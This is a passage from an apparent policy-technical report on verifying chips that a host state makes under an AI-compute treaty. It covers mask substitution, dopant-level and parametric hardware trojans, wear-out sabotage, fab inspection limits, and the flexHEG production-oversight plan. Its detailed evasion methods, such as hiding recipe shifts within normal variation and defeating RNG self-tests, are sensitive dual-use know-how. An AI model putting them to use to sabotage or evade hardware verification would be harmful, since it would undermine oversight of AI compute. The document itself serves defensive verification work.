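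The plant could use an extra mask as well as the approved one, by exposing a wafer through the approved mask in the scanner and then adding a few shapes through the other before developing the resist. The host state might also insert a complete additional patterning step. Either method would take machine time and leave shapes on the wafer that are not in the reference layout.

Direct-write lithography needs no mask, since an electron beam draws the pattern on the wafer. The equipment maker Multibeam, on its page *Security Lithography*, promotes the technology as a way to give each chip a unique identifier. A host state could use the same capability to alter a single die. Direct writing is slow over a whole wafer, but a trojan covers only a tiny part of one. The machine is large, so a treaty could ban it from the plant, but the ban would work only if the wafers never left the building between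 steps.

Even a perfect inspection of the approved masks would miss these methods, but they all change the printed pattern, so imaging the wafer after printing is the natural complement.

### Trusted mask shops

One response is to have someone other than the foundry make the masks, which the NDIA group considered while studying whether the US military could safely use commercial foundries. It found that in an ordinary commercial flow, an adversary could copy the design at any stage from the customer's file to the finished wafer, alter the copy, and try to slip it back into mask making. The group wrote that adding an independent, accredited mask shop when the foundry is not accredited "closes the front and back doors but leaves the windows open". *New Methods to Instill Trust in Semiconductor Fabrication* (Hays, 2017), an earlier presentation of the group's work, similarly described a couple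 of doors as locked and others as still open.

The group was worried mainly about theft, since the foundry still handles the layout and could reconstruct it from a wafer. Theft hardly matters for a treaty chip, because the host state has already approved the design. But the foundry could still tamper with the chip before or after the mask shop does its work, because it prepares the data that the shop receives and chooses which masks go into the scanner. The inspecting state can guard against altered data by checking it as described above, but the host state still controls the choice of masks, wherever they are made.

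NDIA also mentions that thieves could use software to convert electron-microscope images of a mask back into a layout file. Inspectors could do the same, so a finished mask can serve as evidence of what its maker intended to print.

The United States set out to create a trusted mask shop for use with commercial foundries. It already had one tied to a trusted foundry, the GlobalFoundries plant in Vermont, which the Trusted Foundry Program's *Accredited Suppliers* (2017) lists for both mask making and wafer production. The National Academies' *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016) records a Pentagon plan to establish a trusted domestic mask supplier from fiscal year 2017. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017), the plan would equip an existing commercial supplier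 to make masks under SECRET-level security, for processes down to 14 nanometres. The budget was $2 million for that year, plus a planned $7.2 million under the Defense Production Act. In *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 4533(a)(5) of the Defense Production Act*, President Trump then declared the shortfall in trusted advanced photomasks critical to national defence.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a final account of the project, but a secure mask shop of this kind now operates in Boise, Idaho. Photronics' job advertisement *Facilities Technician II* calls the Boise plant a government trusted facility and requires a Secret clearance. In August 2025, Photronics (2025) announced that it had installed a multi-beam writer there for both trusted government work and commercial masks. According to the company's annual report, US government contracts bring in no significant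 share of its revenue, so the trusted work probably depends on a plant that commercial customers pay for.

The project is only a partial model for a treaty. The Pentagon planned to judge it by the number of masks it produced and by how many programmes, process generations and foundries it served. Those counts would not show whether a foundry had used the masks.

If the inspecting state made the masks, the host state would worry about trojans too, and both sides would want to inspect every plate. A mask shop in a third country might be easier to accept, and independent mask makers already operate in several countries. Photronics runs eleven plants in Taiwan, China, South Korea, the United States and Europe, and sold to about 636 customers in 2025.

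### A fingerprint in the mask

IBM has patented a way to tell from a wafer whether the plant used the right mask. In *Secure fingerprinting of a trusted photomask* (2024), a trusted mask maker adds rows of bumps to the edges of some lines. The bumps stick out by 1 to 50 nanometres and repeat every 1 to 1,000 nanometres. Under a microscope they look like ordinary roughness. The mask maker puts at least one set in each part of the circuit, so a forger who redraws one part should destroy the bumps there.

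The bumps leave a matching texture on the wafer. A customer who knows where to look scans those places, derives three measures of roughness from the reflected signal, and combines them into a signature. The patent suggests that a representative at the plant check the first finished wafer before the rest of the order goes ahead, then test later wafers at random in case someone has switched masks. Its images show that bumps up to 5 nanometres high can be made on a mask at various spacings, and its measurements show that the signature changes with the spacing. It reports no attempt to forge a signature.

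A host state that wanted to forge a mask could keep the original for months, image all of it, and compare the images with the mask data. It would not need to know which bumps were deliberate if it could copy them all. The patent's claim that it is nearly impossible to find every mark among the billions of features on a mask is therefore too optimistic here. Copying edges to within a few nanometres would still be much more work than making an ordinary substitute.

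Even a perfect fingerprint proves only that the plant used the approved mask. The marks would still appear if the plant also used an extra mask. Secret marks are also hard to reconcile with the host state's right to know what is on the chip. The inspecting state could give the host state a hash of the fingerprint's design before production and reveal the design afterward, so that the host state could check that the marks were harmless.

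### Inspecting and guarding the plates

Watching the mask writer would achieve little, because an inspector would see a blank enter a closed machine and a plate emerge hours later but could not tell which file the machine had read. Inspectors can do more by recording every blank that goes in and making sure every reject is destroyed, since a plate rejected for a small flaw could still serve as a spare. TMCnet gives the yield of EUV masks as 91 per cent, so a set with 20 of them would produce about two rejects.

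An inspection tool owned by the inspecting state would achieve far more, because it can check each plate against that state's own copy of the data, regardless of who wrote the plate or what the plant's records show. It can also record each plate's random flaws, so that inspectors could recognise the same plate months later without secret marks. The treaty would need to allow time to obtain the tool, since Photronics reports waits of a year or longer for some mask inspection equipment. The host state would want to examine the tool and keep other customers' masks away from it.

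Seals on the pods would show whether anyone had opened one in storage, but they cannot protect a mask in use, because the plant has to open the pod to load the scanner. Controlling custody of the masks can protect them more fully. The US DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program*, which accredits mask makers among other firms, calls for an assured chain of custody for military chips. For treaty masks, both states could keep the masks in a store with two locks, escort each one to the scanner and back, and reinspect some of them without warning. Any replacement for a worn mask would go through the same checks as the original.

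Such close custody is realistic because a treaty might need only a few lots of chips, and each mask would then enter a scanner only a few times. The escorts would still lose sight of the mask once it was inside. A scanner can hold several masks at once, and someone outside cannot tell which one was used for a particular exposure.

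## Changes to doping and process settings

Inspectors can generally catch a foundry's change to the doping of chosen transistors at the masks, but not a change to the recipe for a whole wafer.

### How doping controls a transistor

Pure silicon conducts poorly. Adding a little phosphorus or arsenic supplies spare electrons and makes the silicon n-type. Adding boron leaves gaps called holes, which also carry current, and makes the silicon p-type. Where the two types meet, current flows easily in only one direction.

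A transistor has two small, heavily doped regions, the source and the drain, inside a larger region of the opposite type called a well. The junctions between these regions and the well keep current from leaking out. The gate, a strip of polysilicon (or metal in some newer processes), lies above the gap between source and drain. A high enough voltage on the gate draws carriers into the gap and lets current cross. The minimum voltage needed is called the threshold, and it depends partly on the doping under the gate.

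An inverter, the simplest standard cell, has two transistors. When the input is low, the p-channel transistor connects the output to the supply voltage, so the output is 1. When the input is high, the n-channel transistor connects the output to ground, so the output is 0. Reversing the doping type in the right places makes one of these connections permanent and removes the other.

### Trojans made by doping alone

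Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues designed such an inverter in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013). Reversing the doping of the p-channel transistor's source and drain makes them the same type as the surrounding well, which connects them to it electrically. The well is always wired to the supply voltage, so the output now is too. A similar reversal disconnects the n-channel transistor from ground. The inverter then outputs 1 whatever its input, while its metal, polysilicon, wells and transistor outlines all match the original.

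They applied the idea to a random number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. In the last stage of that design, the AES cipher encrypts a changing number *c* under a key *K* to give the output *r*:

r = AES_K(c)

Both *K* and *c* are 128 bits long and unpredictable, so an outsider has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of guessing *r*. The trojan fixes every bit of *K* and all but *n* bits of *c* at values its owner knows, which improves the owner's chance to one in 2ⁿ. With *n* = 32, there are about 4.3 billion possible outputs, and a computer that tries a billion a second would test them all in under five seconds. The host state could easily find a private key generated this way.

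Each bit is stored in a cell of 32 transistors, and the trojan alters four of them. With *n* = 32, it changes 224 cells, altering 896 transistors in total. The output still looks random because AES scrambles its input thoroughly, and it passed the whole suite of randomness tests published by NIST, the US standards institute.

The generator also tests itself at every power-up. It processes a known sequence, reduces four outputs to a 32-bit checksum and compares that with a stored value. A wrong set of outputs has one chance in 2³² of giving the right checksum, so the attacker simulates different fixed values until one set matches, which takes about two billion tries on average. The altered generator then passes the self-test, which still catches ordinary defects. Intel had left out the usual test ports because they might have exposed secrets, but those ports could also have exposed the registers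 directly.

In *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST*, Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues (2015) proposed two ways to prevent an attacker from choosing constants to suit a known self-test. The test's starting values could depend on a key programmed into the chip after manufacture, or a remote system could send different test patterns each time. For a treaty chip, the inspecting state would have to supply the patterns, because the host state runs both the foundry and the programming line.

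In their other case study, Becker and colleagues altered a chip's power use but not its logic. They worked on an S-box, the part of AES that substitutes one byte for another, built in a style meant to prevent anyone from deducing the key from power measurements. They changed two of its gates by making some transistors stay on permanently and weakening others. The altered circuit still gives correct outputs, but in simulation the energy it used for one combination of inputs rose from about 68 to 121 femtojoules, while the energy for the others hardly changed.

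Someone who knows which combination to look for can recover the key. Simulated power readings matched the prediction for the correct key with a correlation of 0.9971, where 1 is perfect. Three common power-analysis attacks, run without that knowledge, did no better against the altered circuit than against the original. Functional tests can't detect the change because every output is correct.

Becker and colleagues worked with layouts and simulations, but companies were already selling chips that used a similar doping trick to make copying harder. They thought the main difficulty in practice would be learning the design and the test procedure, but this would not hinder the host state.

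### Making the doping visible

*Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that the doping differences in these trojans are visible under an electron microscope. The 2013 paper had treated the trojans as practically invisible to anyone who took the chip apart. That was reasonable, because the heavily doped regions contain only about one impurity atom for every 242 silicon atoms.

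Passive voltage contrast is a method from the analysis of failed chips. The analyst removes the wiring down to the contacts, the small metal plugs that touch the transistors, and scans an electron beam across them. At suitable beam energies, more electrons leave the surface than arrive, so it charges positively. A contact connected to a large conducting region can draw replacement electrons from it, so its voltage stays low and it looks bright. A contact whose junction blocks that supply charges further, pulls some escaping electrons back before they reach the detector, and looks dark. The type of doping determines where the blocking junctions are, and therefore how bright each contact looks.

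The team tested this on a 180-nanometre chip whose cells stored their settings only in their doping. An optical microscope showed almost nothing. The electron microscope distinguished all four combinations of doping type and well type, and a focused ion beam distinguished enough of them to recover the settings.

The number of images an inspector needs depends on which combinations must be distinguished. At 1,500 times magnification, an ordinary p-channel contact looked white and the other three combinations looked black. The stuck gates that Becker and colleagues describe all reverse at least one p-channel contact, so this setting should be enough to find them. Sugawara and colleagues calculated that 77 such images would cover an AES circuit of 15,000 gates. Distinguishing all four combinations takes four times the magnification, and so up to 16 times as many images.

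Imaging the whole example chip, which measures 16 square millimetres, would take about 3,200 images at the lower setting if it were a 180-nanometre chip. At 28 nanometres the features are about 6.4 times smaller, so each image covers about a fortieth of the area and the chip would need roughly 130,000 images, or two million at the higher setting. At ten seconds an image, one microscope would need about two weeks at the lower setting and eight months at the higher one. Checking only the key store, the signing circuit and the random number generator would be much quicker, but the host state could then put its trojan in the processor.

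Instruments have improved since 2014. In *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) used voltage contrast with an ion beam to read stored bits from a 40-nanometre chip. The failure-analysis magazine EDFA (2025) describes how to take apart whole 10-nanometre chips from the back and map the wells with voltage contrast. A map of the wells alone would miss a stuck gate, whose well is normal, so the inspector must also image the smaller regions inside. ASM International describes low-energy electron images that show p-type and n-type contrast at the contacts. *High-Quality Passive Voltage Contrast Imaging* (2026) presents a machine that both removes layers and takes images, because exposure to air on the way to a separate microscope contaminates the surface.

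Doping is still somewhat difficult to image. *He-ion Beam Imaging for Accurate Hardware Trojan Detection* used helium ions because electron images made it hard to tell filler cells from heavily doped silicon. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) expect uniformly good doping images of an entire die to be costly and hard to obtain, and they exclude doping changes from their study. Checking one die for reversed doping is probably feasible at 28 nanometres, but it would be a substantial project and would destroy the chip.

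Voltage contrast also works best when the doping type has been reversed. A transistor with the right type of doping but too little of it, or with a slightly smaller doped area, might look normal.

### Transistors made slightly worse

A parametric trojan shifts an electrical property, such as a transistor's speed, but leaves the circuit's logic as designed. The chip works normally until it runs outside its usual conditions.

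Kumar, Jovanovic and colleagues (2014), in *Parametric Trojans for Fault-Injection Attacks on Cryptographic Hardware*, weakened a few gates in a simulated circuit for the PRINCE cipher by reducing their doped area or doping concentration. The circuit works at its normal supply voltage, but when the voltage drops, the weakened gates sometimes fail before the rest. Comparing faulty outputs with correct ones then reveals the key after about five useful faults. When the voltage is 20 per cent low, the trojan activates with a probability of 0.001. For a 10 per cent drop, Kumar and colleagues put the chance of a useful fault at roughly one in 100,000, so a host state could lower the voltage by that much and collect five over about half a million encryptions.

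Ghandali, Moos and colleagues (2019), in *Side-Channel Hardware Trojan for Provably-Secure SCA-Protected Implementations*, tried a related idea on real chips made in 90- and 65-nanometre processes. Their circuit protects its key by splitting each secret value into three random shares, so that its power draw reveals nothing useful. The protection relies on some correction terms, each of which enters the calculation twice and cancels out. The trojan makes the paths that carry one of these terms slower than everything else. If the clock runs fast enough, both copies arrive too late to provide the protection, but they still cancel, so the output is correct.

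The 65-nanometre chip worked properly up to 33 megahertz and gave wrong answers between 33 and 38 megahertz. Above 38 megahertz it gave correct answers again, but its power draw leaked information about the key. At 25 megahertz, 80 million power measurements showed no leak, while at 50 megahertz, 40 million were enough to recover part of the key. The 90-nanometre chip behaved in much the same way.

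In principle a foundry could slow those paths by altering only a few transistors, for example by raising their thresholds. Ghandali and colleagues instead added delay gates, which enlarged the circuit by almost 0.4 per cent and would show up in any comparison with the reference layout. They did this because their circuit was so fast that even the slowest available cells added too little delay for them to reach the trigger through the chip's clock input. They also had only one attempt at manufacture, and process variation makes exact delays hard to predict. Their chips don't demonstrate an invisible version, but one is plausible because a host state could make several attempts and knows its own process better than any customer.

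Temperature can also trigger a trojan. In *Stealthy parametric hardware Trojans in VLSI Circuits*, Ghandali (2019) describes a random number generator, built from loops of inverters, that becomes predictable at a specific high temperature and works correctly otherwise.

### Chips made to wear out

Every chip eventually wears out, and manufacturers tune their processes so that this takes more than ten years. In *Exploiting Semiconductor Properties for Hardware Trojans*, Shiyanovskii, Wolff and colleagues (2009) consider how a process engineer could shorten a chip's life to between a few months and a few years, and they list four kinds of wear.

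| Wear mechanism | Effect | Conditions that influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Hot carrier injection | Fast-moving carriers lodge in the gate insulator and slow the transistor | Drain doping, channel length, thickness and purity of the insulator |
| Negative bias temperature instability | Charge builds up, mostly in p-channel transistors, and slows them | Nitrogen, boron or water near the insulator |
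| Oxide breakdown | A conducting path forms through the gate insulator | Crystal defects, impurities, roughness, thickness |
| Electromigration | Current pushes metal atoms along a wire until it breaks or touches another | Grain structure and purity of the metal, shape of the wire |

Small shifts matter because lifetime often depends exponentially on the properties of the material. For electromigration, the median time to failure is

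MTTF = A × j⁻ⁿ × exp(Eₐ / kT)

where *j* is the current density, *A* and *n* are constants, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the absolute temperature and Eₐ is the energy an atom needs to move. At 85 °C, lowering Eₐ by a tenth of an electronvolt shortens the lifetime about 25 times, from ten years to less than five months. The wire's initial resistance could be almost unchanged.

Production tests are kept as short as possible, so they miss this kind of damage, which takes days to appear even under accelerated ageing. Shiyanovskii and colleagues argue that the altered process can initially stay within its accepted limits. Their argument is theoretical, as they had not yet simulated the process changes or made a chip with them.

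An attacker has little control over the effect of such a shift. It raises the share of chips that fail early, but nobody can predict which chips will fail or exactly when. Becker and colleagues make the same criticism, and add that such trojans can usually do little except make a chip stop working. *Hardware Trojan by Hot Carrier Injection* (2009) notes that an attacker could cause hot carrier damage by changing the nitrogen content of the gate insulator, or the time or temperature of the heating step, without knowing anything about the circuit. Aiming the damage at particular transistors also requires a change to the design, such as a different supply voltage for part of the chip.

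A host state might still find early failure useful. If its verification chips died after a year, it could blame poor manufacturing and benefit from a gap in monitoring until replacements arrived. The agreement can reduce this benefit, for example by requiring a server to shut down when its verification chip fails.

### Patterns and recipes

An ion implanter sweeps a beam far wider than a transistor over the whole wafer, so it can't target individual transistors. The resist determines where the ions reach the silicon. To reverse the doping of 896 chosen transistors, the foundry therefore has to change the pattern in the resist, using an altered mask, an additional mask, or a machine that writes the pattern with a beam. Of the changes Kumar and colleagues describe, reducing the doped area requires changing a mask, while reducing the dopant concentration requires an extra mask and two extra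 process steps.

Doping trojans are much less alarming for a treaty than they look from the finished chip, where they are nearly invisible. They appear on the mask as ordinary differences in shape, so inspectors who compare every implant mask with the reference layout should find them. Inspectors need to know how the foundry produced the mask data, because foundries calculate some implant patterns from other layers instead of drawing them in the layout file. A foundry could still evade the mask check, for example by using a second set of masks. Imaging the resist before each implant would catch most such evasions, but the plant strips the resist soon afterwards, which destroys the pattern.

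A recipe change lacks this precision. *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022) points out that an attacker could manipulate the recipes for a wide range of fabrication steps, but lowering a dose everywhere makes the whole chip slower or leakier. For a more precise effect, the attacker needs a weak point in the design, meaning a circuit that fails, or fails in a way the attacker can use, before everything else does. Ghandali and colleagues' correction terms are one such weak point, and a generator that depends on the speed of inverter loops may be another.

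The distinction holds well enough to guide inspection, but it has exceptions. The most important arises because designers mix transistors with different thresholds. Ghandali and colleagues' chips used cells with low, standard and high thresholds, which a foundry typically sets with separate implants, so changing one implant's dose affects only the cells in that class. If the random number generator were the only circuit on the chip to use high-threshold cells, a recipe change could target it almost as precisely as a new mask could. Memory cells and the larger transistors that drive the chip's pins often have their own implants too. The designers of a verification chip can avoid this problem by using few threshold classes and making sure that no security-critical circuit is the only one using a given class.

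The layout can also make a general process setting affect only some features. For example, some mask shapes print only above a certain exposure dose. Similarly, tilting the wafer during an implant puts some transistors in the shadow of the resist or the gate, depending on which way they face. In both cases, shapes that inspectors can examine beforehand determine which features are affected.

The host state could use the joint review to introduce a weak point, by arguing for a circuit that is correct on paper but has one path with very little timing margin. The reference layout would contain no trojan, but a modest recipe change would later create one. The inspecting state should therefore simulate the critical circuits far outside the foundry's stated range of variation, and ask for changes wherever one part fails long before the rest.

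A recipe can target individual chips more easily than individual transistors. A scanner can use a different dose or focus for each exposure, so the host state could treat one group of 48 example chips differently from the others on the wafer. It could also loosen process controls, test every die, and keep the few that happened to have a useful flaw. That would work only if the host state chose which chips to install, and a treaty can instead let the inspecting state choose them or require that they be drawn by lottery.

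### Logs, test structures and measurements

Chipmakers already check for drift in process recipes with test structures, which are simple devices such as single transistors, resistors and loops of inverters. These structures usually sit in the narrow strips between dies, where the saw will cut, and go through every process step with the chips. Probes measure their threshold voltages, currents and resistances, and plant staff investigate readings outside set limits.

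Test structures respond to recipe changes but are nearly useless for detecting pattern changes, because an altered mask can reverse the doping inside the die while leaving the test structures correct. The table lists the traces each alteration would leave if the records were not falsified. How far inspectors can rely on machine logs is a separate problem.

| Alteration | Machine logs | Test structures | Electrical behaviour of the chip |
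|---|---|---|---|
| Doping reversed with a substitute mask | Same steps, doses and times; perhaps a different mask identity | Normal | Normal outputs; tiny change in power |
| Doping weakened at chosen gates with an extra mask | An extra mask and extra process steps | Normal | Rare faults at low voltage |
| Dose or heating changed across the wafer | Changed settings | Shifted readings, possibly within limits | General change in speed or leakage; odd behaviour at a weak point |
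| Process changed to speed up wear | Changed gas, time or temperature | Often normal at first; early failure under stress | Normal until the chip ages |

The host state could hide a deliberate shift within normal variation. Suppose threshold readings on a lot have a standard deviation of 10 millivolts and the plant accepts anything within 30 millivolts of the target. Nearly every reading would still pass after a shift of 10 millivolts. Inspectors could average nine readings from each of 25 wafers, which would reduce the random error to about 0.7 millivolts and reveal the shift. But if the averages of untampered lots commonly differ by 8 millivolts, a 10-millivolt difference does not prove tampering, however many readings the inspectors take.

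Comparing lots with one another also fails if the host state ran the altered recipe from the beginning. It is better to compare each lot with the transistor properties that the foundry stated when both sides approved the design. The treaty could set narrow limits around those values and require that any lot outside them be rejected, whether the cause was tampering or carelessness. This would be wasteful by commercial standards but affordable for a few lots of small chips.

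Designers can also put inverter loops on every die, beside the critical circuits and made from the same classes of transistor. The inspecting state could measure the loops' speed on finished chips with its own equipment. Becker and colleagues warn that a foundry can alter detection circuits as well, and that simulation often can't predict accurately enough what those circuits should read. The layout checks therefore have to cover the loops too, and the loops are mainly useful for comparing chips and lots.

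Whole-chip power measurements are much weaker evidence. Becker and colleagues say these measurements typically reveal a trojan only if it is at most three or four orders of magnitude smaller than the design. An altered storage cell still has 28 working transistors, and the S-box trojan changes two gates.

Tests outside the chip's rated conditions are more promising. Ghandali and colleagues' chips failed and then recovered as the clock sped up, which a normal circuit should not do, so a slow sweep of the clock would have exposed them. A stealthier version would fail over a narrower range of clock speeds, so the sweep would need finer steps. Lowering the voltage on many chips could expose other trojans, because random weak spots should fall in different places on each chip, whereas an altered mask would weaken the same gates every time. Kumar and colleagues argue that their faults look like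 the random failures of any chip at low voltage, but that may be true only when a chip is tested alone. The inspecting state could run millions of encryptions on each of several dozen chips at reduced voltage and look for faults that cluster.

The practical check for ageing is to wear out a sample of chips. *Hardware Trojan by Hot Carrier Injection* describes a test that keeps chips at −55 °C and maximum supply voltage for 160 to 240 hours, checking them every 24 hours, and then bakes them at 250 °C for a day. If a degraded chip recovers after baking, hot carriers were probably the cause. Other kinds of wear need different tests, mostly at high temperature. A commercial plant can't hold up production for ten days and sacrifice good chips, but an inspecting state could do both at home while keeping the rest of the lot in sealed storage.

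## What a resident inspector can see in an automated cleanroom

Trojan-free masks and an agreed recipe are useful only if the plant uses them on every wafer throughout the two or three months of fabrication. A resident inspector can follow the wafers for that whole period, but nearly everything that shapes the chip happens inside closed, software-controlled machines.

### The factory floor

A visitor to a modern wafer factory sees hardly any wafers. Hoists on ceiling rails move them between machines in sealed plastic carriers that hold up to 25 each. Learn Semis' *Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a set of study notes, gives the hoists' speed as 60 to 100 metres a minute. A hoist lowers the carrier onto a shelf at the front of a machine, the machine opens the carrier's door from its own side, and a robot arm moves the wafers inside. When the machine has finished, the arm puts them back and a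 hoist collects the carrier.

A wafer lot goes through this hundreds of times. According to Averroes' *Semiconductor Manufacturing Process*, an advanced logic chip needs more than 1,000 steps. Plants allow about one and a half to two days per mask layer, much of it spent waiting, so the example chip's 40 layers take 60 to 80 days. ALKU's *10 Semiconductor Manufacturing Process Steps to Enhance Business Efficiency* gives an average of 12 weeks for a standard wafer and 14 to 20 weeks for more advanced processes.

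Staffing varies even more. Bosch's 40-year-old site in Roseville, California, had about 250 employees, according to INFICON's *FabTime Newsletter* (2025). TSMC's new site in Arizona had more than 3,000 in the same year. Few of these employees need to stand beside a machine. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Smart Manufacturing Makes Gains in Chip Industry*, an executive at the packaging company Amkor points out that even a factory with an empty floor needs people to oversee the control systems and maintain the equipment.

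Software makes most of the routine decisions, so an inspector will often see nobody choosing the recipe a machine runs. *Semiconductor Fabs III*, an account by an engineer at a less advanced plant, follows an imaginary lot through the line. The factory software stores the list of steps, sends the lot to a free machine, checks that machine's settings against a stored list, selects the recipe and starts the run. At some steps it also adjusts the time, power or pressure based on measurements from the previous step.

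Older plants give an observer more to look at. INFICON describes a Wolfspeed factory in North Carolina that ran two factory software systems and had machines spread over several buildings, with operators delivering the wafer lots. Until the factory installed software to track the lots, it relied more heavily on paper slips that travelled with the wafers. Inspectors there could watch people at work, but would also lose sight of the wafers more often.

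### What eyes and cameras can settle

Following a treaty's own wafers closely is practical. Suppose the two states order three lots of the example chip, about 300,000 dies before losses, and each lot makes 600 stops in 75 days. Together the lots would make 24 stops a day, or one an hour on average, so an inspector could attend nearly all of them. Keeping one post filled day and night takes about five people. Patrolling the whole plant would be impractical by comparison, since a one-minute look at each of 1,000 machines takes almost 17 hours.

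| Event | What an inspector or camera can record | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A carrier docks at a machine | Which carrier, which machine, how long | Whether the same wafers come out |
| A mask goes into a scanner | Which mask, and who loaded it | Which mask the scanner used for each exposure |
| An implanter runs | When the lot went in and came out | The type of ion, its energy and the dose |
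| A furnace or etcher runs | When the lot went in and came out | The gases, temperature and pressure |
| An engineer opens a machine | Who, when, and which parts went in or out | Any change to the machine's software |
| Someone edits a recipe from a desk | Nothing on the factory floor | The whole event |

Wafers usually carry an engraved number that a camera can read, but the host state could engrave the same number on a second wafer. Some furnaces process more than a hundred wafers at once and store several carriers inside, where the host could swap one wafer for another. Inspectors could reduce this risk by searching these furnaces before the lot arrives.

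Timing a machine from outside reveals little about the dose. For an ion implanter, the dose *D*, in ions per square centimetre, is

D = I × t / (q × A)

where *I* is the beam current that reaches the wafer, *t* is the time, *q* is the charge of one ion and *A* is the wafer's area. At 5 milliamperes, it takes about 23 seconds to put 10¹⁵ ions on each square centimetre of a 300-millimetre wafer. At 4.5 milliamperes, the same 23 seconds give a dose 10 per cent lower, and nobody outside would notice. The machine measures its own current, but the host state controls that reading.

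Timing the scanner is a better way to detect an extra exposure. A scanner that handles 200 wafers an hour needs about seven and a half minutes for a lot, and exposing every die again through a second mask would add several minutes. The host state could hide the delay by running the scanner slowly from the first day, so inspectors would need to know how fast it should run, which its manufacturer could tell them.

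Ordinary production also has many exceptions that could hide cheating. *Semiconductor Fabs III* describes software that sends three wafers ahead of the other 22 as a test, and engineers who split a lot, run the parts under different settings and merge them again. Three wafers of the example chip carry about 12,000 dies, which might be more than a cheating state needs. A treaty could ban experiments on the lots it covers, require each lot to stay together and reject any wafer that left the agreed route. A commercial plant could probably tolerate this for three lots.

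### What machine logs can add

The plant's records cover much of what an observer misses. They include readings from sensors inside the machines, measurements of wafers between steps, each lot's history and each machine's maintenance history. Some maintenance notes are hand-typed and include details such as the serial numbers of new parts and how many seconds into a recipe a wafer was when the machine stopped.

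*Semiconductor Fabs III* estimates that 1,000 machines, each reporting 250 signals once a second, produce 125 gigabytes of data an hour, or about 1,000 terabytes a year. Newer machines can report 100 times as often. Recording only the machines that handle treaty lots, and only while they do so, would reduce this to an amount the inspecting state could store and analyse.

The host state can falsify a record at any point between the sensor and the final report. It could fit a sensor that reads high, change the software in the machine's controller, or edit the factory's database afterwards. Outsiders might also be able to falsify records. SEMI's *Breaking Point* lists compromised vendor accounts and insecure remote maintenance among the ways into factory systems, and *Industry Pushes For Fab Tool Security Standards* (Lapedus, 2020) reports that old equipment is a particular weakness. If inspectors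 found a false record, the host state could therefore blame a third country, and the accusation might be true.

It would be better for the inspecting state to put its own recorder at each machine's data port than to copy the factory's database each night, because a nightly copy would protect the records only from that night onwards. The recorder could hash the readings as they left the machine and send home only the hashes, while the host state kept the readable data. Later the inspecting state could ask for a random selection of the data and check it against the hashes. Most of the plant's secrets would stay in the plant. The host state could no longer alter readings later, so it would have to invent any false ones while the machine was running, before it knew which wafers the inspectors would test.

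However, hashing can't show whether the recorded readings were true. The host state could feed the recorder signals from an earlier run without tampering. Under proposals to hash the traffic of AI data centres, inspectors could address this problem by repeating a computation and comparing the results, but nobody can repeat an etch on the same wafer. The wafer is the only independent evidence, so a sealed log is most useful when inspectors can compare it with their own measurements, such as the thickness of a film that a furnace supposedly grew in 40 minutes.

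Digital signatures and hashes that tie together the design files, the manufacturing records and the finished silicon would help against someone who swaps chips after they leave an honest factory, but not against a dishonest factory. The signed edit logs that Bloom and colleagues proposed would not protect against a dishonest factory either. Industry proposals for tracing chips tend to blur this point. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* quotes a speaker who recommends such signatures and hashes, and the article presents them as a way to prevent trojan insertion.

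### The flexHEG plan for overseeing production

The most detailed plan for policing such a factory was written for a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), a small processor that monitors how an AI chip is used, inside an enclosure that reveals or resists tampering. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) want third parties to be able to verify that the system works as expected and has no backdoors or deliberate flaws.

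*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how an international body could oversee production of this processor. The body would lock the plant's machines to the approved design as far as possible, so that making anything else would need its representative's permission. Cameras would run continuously, and observers would be on site at all times, perhaps one from each major bloc. The plant would restrict access and check workers' backgrounds for ties to intelligence agencies, and chips would travel between facilities in tamper-evident packaging.

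The rest of the plan covers finished chips. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every chip at a randomly chosen site, and would examine perhaps one finished device in a thousand much more closely. Customers would receive randomly selected chips, and security researchers could obtain samples to attack. Aarne and Petrie also propose publishing the procedures, paying people who find flaws in them, and asking authorised teams, including intelligence agencies, to try to compromise production.

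The machine lock is the most original item and the hardest to apply. A furnace or an etcher runs a recipe that may serve hundreds of different chips, so it can't be locked to one design. The scanner is the main exception, because it holds the mask. On the other machines, the lock would have to enforce approved recipes while allowing the software's normal adjustments. Because the lock would sit inside equipment that the host state's engineers regularly open for repairs, inspectors would need to attend every repair and then check that the lock still worked.

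One observer from each bloc can follow a few lots, but cannot watch an engineer opening another machine at the same time. Cameras can fill that gap if the inspecting state owns them and records their output itself. The host state would want to approve where they point. This part of the plan is cheap and should work, but it can show only the movements of carriers, masks and people.

Access controls and background checks would help much less, because the host state commands the whole workforce and would probably run the checks as well. Aarne and Petrie say the participating states are the main attackers to worry about. An access record kept by the inspectors would still help them decide whom to interview about a suspicious repair.

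Tamper-evident packaging works well between the factory and a test site, but it does little inside the factory, where machines open each carrier hundreds of times. A seal could protect a wafer lot stored overnight if an inspector were there to remove it in the morning.

The random draws and outside tests are stronger because they don't depend on who controls the plant. The trial attacks may deserve more attention than they get in the plan. The two states could run a practice lot and have a team try to slip a harmless, agreed change past the inspectors. A few such trials would give a treaty's drafters evidence of how often inspectors notice a change, which they would otherwise have to guess.

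Aarne and Petrie describe these measures as several largely independent layers of protection. An attacker would have to alter several machines unnoticed, steer the bad chips to a corrupt test site, and avoid detection in the final sample. They think this would be extremely difficult even for a small number of chips. Their estimate seems too optimistic where the host state runs the plant, because one ministry could order staff to bypass the locks, the access controls and the staff checks. They argue more convincingly that even imperfect oversight would probably make production a less attractive target than the finished devices. A state that will hold the chips in its own data centres for years has plenty of time to attack them there.

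### The case for doing without a shared chip

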